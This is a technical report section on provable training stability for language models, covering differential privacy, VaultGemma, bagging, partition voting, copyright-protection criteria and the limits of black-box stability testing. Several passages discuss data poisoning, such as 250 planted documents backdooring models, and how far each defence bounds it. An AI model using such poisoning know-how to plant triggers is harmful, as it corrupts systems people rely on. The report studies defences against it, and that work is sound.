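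## Training methods that guarantee stability, and the limits of testing for it

Differential privacy is a guarantee about training that holds for every choice of example, including one picked by an attacker or by someone who wants their data erased. McKenna, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*, give the standard definition. A training procedure $A$ is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differentially private if, for any neighbouring datasets $S$ and $S'$ and any set $O$ of possible trained models,

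$$\mathbb{P}[A(S)\in O] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\mathbb{P}[A(S')\in O] + \delta.$$

The probabilities are over training noise, and $\delta$ is a small slack. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, one example can make an outcome at most about 1.1 times as likely, apart from the slack. At $\varepsilon = 2$ the factor is 7.4.

### Clipping gradients and adding noise

Developers usually obtain this guarantee with a form of private gradient descent called DP-SGD, which Abadi and colleagues introduced in 2016. Each step works as follows:

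1. Draw a random batch and compute each example's gradient separately.
2. Clip the gradients by shortening any that is longer than a set length $C$ to exactly $C$.
3. Add up the gradients, then add Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma C$ to every coordinate of the sum.
4. Divide by the batch size and pass the result to the optimizer.

After clipping, removing an example moves the sum by at most $C$. The noise hides this shift because a given noisy sum is about as likely with the example as without it, except in extreme draws of the noise, which $\delta$ covers. Random batches help too, since a given example is missing from most of them. A program called a privacy accountant then combines all the steps into one $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ for the whole run.

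The argument doesn't require the loss to be convex or smooth, so the network can be a transformer. In the two-copy proof for ordinary gradient descent, later steps could amplify a small difference between two runs without limit. In private training, the noise hides the difference at every step, before later steps can amplify it. The optimizer can be Adam because it only receives the noisy gradients.

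### From privacy to stability

Let $p$ be the probability of some outcome after training on $S$, and $p'$ its probability after training on $S'$. Applying the definition to the outcome, and then to its opposite with the datasets exchanged, gives

$$p \le e^{\varepsilon}p' + \delta, \qquad 1-p' \le e^{\varepsilon}(1-p) + \delta.$$

Adding the two inequalities and solving for the difference gives

$$p - p' \le \frac{e^{\varepsilon} - 1 + 2\delta}{e^{\varepsilon}+1}.$$

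For a loss between 0 and 1, the expected value is the average, over all thresholds from 0 to 1, of the probability that the loss exceeds the threshold. Each of these probabilities obeys the limit, so the expected loss does too. With negligible $\delta$, the training procedure is therefore uniformly stable, for the loss averaged over training noise, with

$$\beta \le \frac{e^{\varepsilon}-1}{e^{\varepsilon}+1}.$$

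This limit is 0.05 at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and 0.76 at $\varepsilon = 2$. The limit of 0.76 is too weak to rule out the memorization score of 0.65 that Zhang and colleagues measured for a news item. However, the original definition gives a much tighter limit for rare outcomes. If a model trained without a document would comply with a dangerous request 0.1% of the time, one trained with it at $\varepsilon = 2$ would comply at most 0.74% of the time, apart from the slack.

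The guarantee concerns the distribution of trained models, so it limits changes in both the average and the disagreement between runs. It does not limit the single-run effect. With a fixed seed, removing an example still changes the weights slightly, and the runs with and without it could end with different answers, as long as such changes nearly balance out across seeds.

For a group of $k$ examples, chaining the definition replaces $\varepsilon$ with $k\varepsilon$ and raises the slack to $\delta(e^{k\varepsilon}-1)/(e^{\varepsilon}-1)$. Ignoring the slack, the largest possible shifts in the expected loss are:

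| $\varepsilon$ | 1 example | 5 examples | 20 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.24 | 0.76 |
| 1 | 0.46 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.76 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

### VaultGemma

*VaultGemma* (2025) describes a language model with 1 billion parameters that Google's VaultGemma Team trained with differential privacy throughout pre-training. The team used the same 13 trillion tokens as Gemma 2 27B, which was trained without differential privacy. At release, the team called VaultGemma the largest open-weight language model trained privately from the start. Developers more often apply differential privacy only to fine-tuning, which does not limit the effect of individual pre-training documents.

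VaultGemma's guarantee is $\varepsilon \le 2$ and $\delta \le 1.1\times10^{-10}$ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. A long document fills several sequences, and the team's sampling could include the same document up to seven times, with each copy counted separately. The guarantee for a whole document, or for everything one person wrote, is therefore weaker. For 13 sequences, the group formula gives a $\delta$ above 1, which guarantees nothing. The guarantee also does not cover the tokenizer, which the team took from earlier models without privacy protection.

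For a single sequence, the published training settings imply a much better limit than 0.76. Let $q$ be the chance that a given sequence is in a given batch, and $T$ the number of steps. At each step, the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how far apart two distributions are) between training with and without the sequence is at most $q^2(e^{1/\sigma^2}-1)$. These amounts add up over the run, and Pinsker's inequality turns the total into a limit on the change in any probability:

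$$|p - p'| \le \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\,T q^2\,\big(e^{1/\sigma^2}-1\big)}.$$

The team trained for 100,000 steps with $\sigma = 0.614$ and about 518,000 sequences per batch. The 13 trillion tokens contain about 12.7 billion sequences, so $q$ is about 0.00004 and the limit is about 0.03. The reported $\varepsilon$ is as high as 2 because $\delta$ is so small that $\varepsilon$ has to cover extremely unlikely draws of the noise.

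A limit of 0.03 is useful for questions about one short text, but applying it repeatedly, one sequence at a time, makes it vacuous after about 30 sequences. It therefore gives no guarantee against the 250 planted documents that were enough to create a backdoor in ordinary models. Such an attack might still fail against VaultGemma, but the theory does not guarantee that it would.

The team also tested for verbatim copying by giving the model the first 50 tokens of about a million training samples and checking whether it continued with the next 50. They found no exact or near copies, although every ordinary Gemma model they tested produced some.

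### The price of private training

The team compared VaultGemma with Gemma 3 1B, a newer ordinary model of the same size, and with the much older GPT-2. The scores are percentages of correct answers:

| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

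The team concludes that private training now produces models about as useful as ordinary models from roughly five years earlier. The largest relative loss in the table is on TriviaQA, as Feldman's argument about rare examples would predict, since many facts appear in only a few documents. Gemma 3 also benefits from a newer training recipe, so privacy does not account for the whole difference.

Longer answers show the same pattern. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) measured how much of the models' writing was factually correct. On science topics, VaultGemma averaged 39.5%, Gemma 3 1B 50.4% and GPT-2 39.1%. On AI topics, the averages were 43.2%, 51.9% and 27.7%, respectively.

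Private training also takes far more computation for a model of a given size. It adds noise of a fixed size to each coordinate of the summed gradient, so the total length of the noise grows with the square root of the number of parameters. With a billion parameters and VaultGemma's settings, the noise in the averaged gradient is about 0.04 times the clipping length. Cutting the batches to 1,000 sequences with the same noise would raise this to about 19 times the clipping length, far larger than the gradient itself.

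VaultGemma therefore used about 530 million tokens in each batch and some 53 trillion in total, or about four passes over the data. The same computation would train an ordinary model with about 50 billion parameters at 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio Souly and colleagues used.

McKenna and colleagues studied this trade-off by training BERT models with 4 million to 778 million parameters at 18 noise levels. They found that the best model size for a given amount of computation is typically at least ten times smaller with privacy than without. Careful choice of model size, batch size and number of steps reduced the computation needed by a factor of 5 to 100 compared with baseline settings. Beyond some point, though, more computation hardly lowered the loss unless they also had more data or accepted a larger $\varepsilon$. The VaultGemma Team adapted this method to their model and predicted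 its final loss to within 1%.

### Averaging over random subsets

Averaging the outputs of many models can provide stability without changing how each model trains. In bagging, a developer draws many random subsets of the data, trains a model on each, and averages their predictions. Soloff, Barber and Willett (2023), in *Bagging Provides Assumption-free Stability*, proved a stability guarantee for bagging any learner with bounded outputs, however unstable that learner is on its own.

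The reason is easiest to see if each example enters a subset independently with probability $p$, and the output for a given prompt lies between 0 and 1. Suppose the developer trains so many models that the average no longer depends on which subsets chance selected. Removing example $i$ then leaves the average over those subsets that did not contain it. The resulting change $\Delta_i$ can be large only if the output is strongly correlated with the presence of $i$. No bounded output can be strongly correlated with many independent coin tosses at once, and the exact limit is

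$$\sum_{i=1}^n \Delta_i^2 \le \frac{p}{4(1-p)}.$$

At most $p/(4(1-p)t^2)$ examples can therefore change the output by more than $t$. With subsets of half the data and $t = 0.05$, the limit is 100 examples, regardless of the dataset's size. The guarantee holds for every dataset and every prompt, including prompts unlike anything in the data.

But the hundred exceptions may be the documents someone wants to ask about. Soloff and colleagues give an example using a learner like the lookup table from an earlier section, which outputs 1 for an input it has trained on and 0 for any other. After averaging with $p = 1/2$, removing any training example still changes the output at its own input by 0.5, so bagging allows every training example to have a memorization score of 0.5. In general, no single example can change the average by more than $p$, and Soloff and colleagues prove that no lower worst-case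 limit holds for all learners. Lowering the limit requires smaller subsets, which usually make the models less accurate.

*Algorithmic stability implies training-conditional coverage for distribution-free prediction methods* (2023) extends the average guarantee to the removal of several examples. If each model trains on a fraction $p$ of the data, removing $k$ examples can change the average by up to $1-(1-p)^k$, the chance that a subset contained at least one of them. For 250 planted documents, this limit is 0.92 even if each model trains on only 1% of the data.

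Soloff and colleagues tested bagging in small simulations with 10,000 models each. A decision tree trained on 500 examples was highly unstable alone but satisfied the guarantee after averaging. A small neural network violated the guarantee only slightly on its own, and averaging made it more stable.

A language model's probability for the next token is bounded, so the theorem applies to it, but the guarantee requires very many models. Suppose a developer with a billion documents wants at most 200 of them to change a given probability by more than 0.1. The theorem for a finite number of models guarantees this with about 14,000 models, each trained on half the corpus. Training them takes about 7,000 times the computation of one ordinary run, and producing each token requires running all 14,000. That many models may not be necessary, so fewer could be enough in practice.

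### Voting over disjoint parts of the data

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) assigns each training example to one of $k$ parts by a fixed rule that depends only on the example's content. It trains a classifier on each part and predicts the class that gets the most votes. Adding or deleting an example changes only one part, and so at most one vote.

This is the majority vote from the start of the report, except that trained networks cast the votes. If the leading class has $n_1$ votes and the runner-up $n_2$, each changed vote can narrow the lead by at most 2. No change of up to

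$$\Big\lfloor \frac{n_1 - n_2 - \text{tie}}{2} \Big\rfloor$$

insertions or deletions can alter the answer, where "tie" is 1 if the runner-up would win a tie and 0 otherwise. With 620 votes against 299, the result is 160. After 160 votes switch sides, the count is still 460 to 459. Replacing an example counts as two changes, because the new example may belong to a different part.

Levine and Feizi also make each classifier a deterministic function of its part of the training data by sorting the examples before training and using the part's number as the random seed. The guarantee therefore covers the single-run counterfactual, unlike the guarantees of differential privacy and bagging. It also protects the final answer, which a small change in probability could otherwise flip.

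The networks become less accurate as the parts get smaller. The last column below gives the number of insertions or deletions at which half of the test images still have a correct and guaranteed label:

| Data | Parts | Accuracy of one network | Accuracy of the vote | Changes tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
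| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 23.2% | 44.5% | none |

A network can learn a lot from 50 of MNIST's handwritten digits, but not from 50 CIFAR-10 images. On CIFAR-10, splitting the training data into more parts weakens the guarantee because the networks agree less often. By comparison, Jordan's small classifier reached 94% accuracy when trained on all of CIFAR-10.

If an attacker can change only the labels, all the networks can share features learned from the unlabelled images. With this approach, a vote among networks trained on 1,000 parts of CIFAR-10 reached 89.0% accuracy and tolerated 392 changed labels. This does not help a language model much, since an attacker would change the text itself.

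For a language model, the networks could vote on each next token. If 250 changes to the training data cannot alter the winning token at any position in an answer, they cannot alter the answer, because the text before each token also stays the same. Withstanding 250 planted documents requires a lead of at least 500 votes, and so at least 500 parts. Splitting the corpus of the 13-billion-parameter model in Souly and colleagues' experiments into 500 parts would leave about 520 million tokens in each, enough for a 26-million-parameter model at the same ratio of tokens to parameters.

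Training 500 such models would take less computation than training the single large one, but no model would learn from more than 0.2% of the corpus, and every token would require the 500 models to agree almost unanimously. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that, if its conjecture is true, training the most data-efficient learner on separate parts of the data and taking a vote comes within a constant factor of the best possible protection.

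### Deleting data

These methods also reduce the computation needed to meet a deletion request. With voting, a developer can delete an example from its part of the data and retrain only that part's model. The other models never used the example, so the result is exactly what training from scratch without it would have produced. With 500 equal parts, this takes a five-hundredth of the original training computation. But if 500 people each ask for one randomly placed document to be deleted, the developer has to retrain about 316 of the 500 models.

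With bagging, a developer can delete one training example without retraining. The developer drops every model whose subset contained the example and averages the rest, which are a random sample of the models that could have been trained without it. If each subset contains half the data, deleting ten examples would leave only about 14 of 14,000 models.

Developers can use the same step to answer counterfactual questions. To estimate how the averaged model would have behaved without a document, they can compare the full average with the average over models trained without that document. Feldman and Zhang used the same comparison to measure influence.

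Differential privacy gives an approximate answer without changing the model, because a private model already satisfies a version of Yoon and colleagues' standard for unlearning. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the match with retrained models is close. At $\varepsilon = 2$, an outcome with a 1% chance after retraining could have a 7.4% chance in the existing model. Each further deletion weakens the guarantee, as the table for groups shows. The definition compares datasets chosen before training, so it doesn't automatically cover people who withdraw their data because of something the released model output.

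### Near access-freeness

Copyright law raises a similar counterfactual question, because infringement requires both access to a work and substantial similarity to it. In *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* (2023), Vyas, Kakade and Barak propose a criterion called near access-freeness, which compares a generative model with a "safe" model trained without access to the work. In its strictest form, a model $m$ satisfies the criterion for a prompt $x$ if, for every copyrighted work $c$ and every output $y$,

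$$m(y\mid x) \le 2^{k_x}\,\text{safe}_c(y\mid x),$$

where a smaller $k_x$ means stronger protection. If the safe model would almost never print a long passage from a novel, then $m$ almost never prints it either.

Their construction works with any training algorithm. It splits the data into two disjoint halves and trains a model on each, $q_1$ and $q_2$. If a work appears only once in the data, at least one of the two models never saw it. The combined model gives each output the smaller of the two probabilities, rescaled so that they add up to 1:

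$$m(y\mid x) = \frac{\min\{q_1(y\mid x),\,q_2(y\mid x)\}}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \min\{q_1(y\mid x),\,q_2(y\mid x)\}.$$

Suppose $q_1$ has memorized a passage and prints it with probability $0.1$, while $q_2$ prints it with probability $10^{-20}$. If the two models otherwise mostly agree, so that $Z = 0.8$, the combined model prints the passage with probability at most $1.25\times10^{-20}$.

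This method takes much less computation than the others because it trains only two models, each on half the data. Vyas and colleagues report that quality did not fall significantly in experiments on text and images. However, the guarantee is narrower. The safe model is trained on half the data, so it is not the model the developer would have produced by leaving out only the work in question. The criterion also gives no protection if both halves contain a copy of the work.

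*Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (2025) proves that a model can meet the criterion and still enable verbatim copying. The guarantee covers a single prompt that is independent of the training data, but not a series of prompts or a single prompt built from a work's ideas, which copyright does not protect. For example, a limit of a factor of 1.25 per answer compounds to a factor of nearly 5 billion over 100 answers, so a user could get around the limit by requesting a book in pieces.

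### Testing a learner from outside

Most developers use none of these methods, so it would be useful to test whether an ordinary training procedure is stable anyway. Kim and Barber (2021), in *Black-box tests for algorithmic stability*, proved that this is nearly impossible without assumptions about the procedure. They call a learner stable if removing one training example has probability at most $d$ of changing its prediction at a random new input by more than a chosen tolerance. This average form of stability is much weaker than uniform stability.

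The tester in their theorem has $N$ examples from an unknown distribution and wants to certify stability for training sets of size $n$. They may run the learner on any datasets they like, real or invented, as often as they like, and choose each one in light of earlier results. They may not read its code. Whatever the learner and the distribution, the test must certify an unstable learner with probability at most $\alpha$. If the true probability of a large change is $d^* \le d$, the chance that such a test correctly certifies the learner is at most about

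$$\alpha\Big(\frac{1-d^*}{1-d}\Big)^{N/n}.$$

Suppose $\alpha$ and $d$ are both 0.05 and the tester has only the training set, so $N = n$. Even a perfectly stable learner, with $d^* = 0$, then passes at most 5.3% of the time, compared with 5% for a test that ignores the learner and certifies it at random.

The proof modifies a stable learner so that it produces a corrupted model whenever its training data contains one particular value, and changes the data distribution so that this value occasionally appears. The modified learner is unstable, but a tester who never tries that value sees no difference. The modified learner resembles a model with a backdoor, except that the trigger is in the training data instead of the prompt.

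More data makes testing possible. The tester can collect 59 separate datasets of size $n$, train on each with and without one example, and certify the learner if none of the 59 predictions changes much. An unstable learner passes with probability at most $0.95^{59}$, or just under 5%, and a perfectly stable one always passes. Kim and Barber show that this test is essentially the best possible when data is limited. The tester can do hardly any better by inspecting the trained models or by knowing that they all belong to a simple class, such as linear functions.

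Their proof requires data that can take infinitely many values, and text cannot if its length is limited. Luo and Barber (2024), in *Is Algorithmic Stability Testable?*, remove this restriction and also limit the tester's computation. If the tester can use $B$ training examples in total, summed over all runs, the chance of certifying a stable learner is at most

$$\alpha\Big(\frac{1-d^*}{1-d}\Big)^{B/n},$$

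even with unlimited data. The reason is that a learner might misbehave only under certain random seeds, which a tester with few runs would probably miss. For deterministic learners they prove nearly the same limit, provided that no single data point is very common. With $\alpha = d = 0.05$, a tester who can afford only ten full training runs would certify a perfectly stable learner at most 8% of the time.

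Luo and Barber find that when data is scarce, the only general alternative is essentially to try every possible value of the data. That may be feasible for a table with a few yes-or-no columns, but with VaultGemma's vocabulary of 256,000 tokens, there are more than $10^{5{,}500}$ possible sequences of 1,024 tokens.

These theorems limit only the certification of stability. Showing that a learner is unstable can be much easier, because one pair of runs with a large difference refutes a claim of uniform stability, as in Karp and colleagues' experiments. A developer can also split a large corpus into 59 parts and test stability at that smaller size. But to conclude anything about the full-sized run, the developer must assume something about how stability changes with scale that no black-box test can establish.

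Kim and Barber leave open whether one can test for a weaker property, stability on a given dataset when one more random example is added. This is closer to what a developer with a single corpus wants to know, though it would not cover an example that somebody selected. Luo and Barber suggest studying learning algorithms whose workings are partly known, such as a simple regression on features produced by a complicated network.

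These limits don't apply to someone who can read the training code and prove that it is stable, as is possible for DP-SGD and for voting among models trained on disjoint parts of the data. An outside auditor would still have to confirm that the developer ran that code on the stated data. One way is to repeat parts of the training run and compare the resulting weights bit for bit, as X did with Pythia. This requires access to the data, the saved states and matching hardware.
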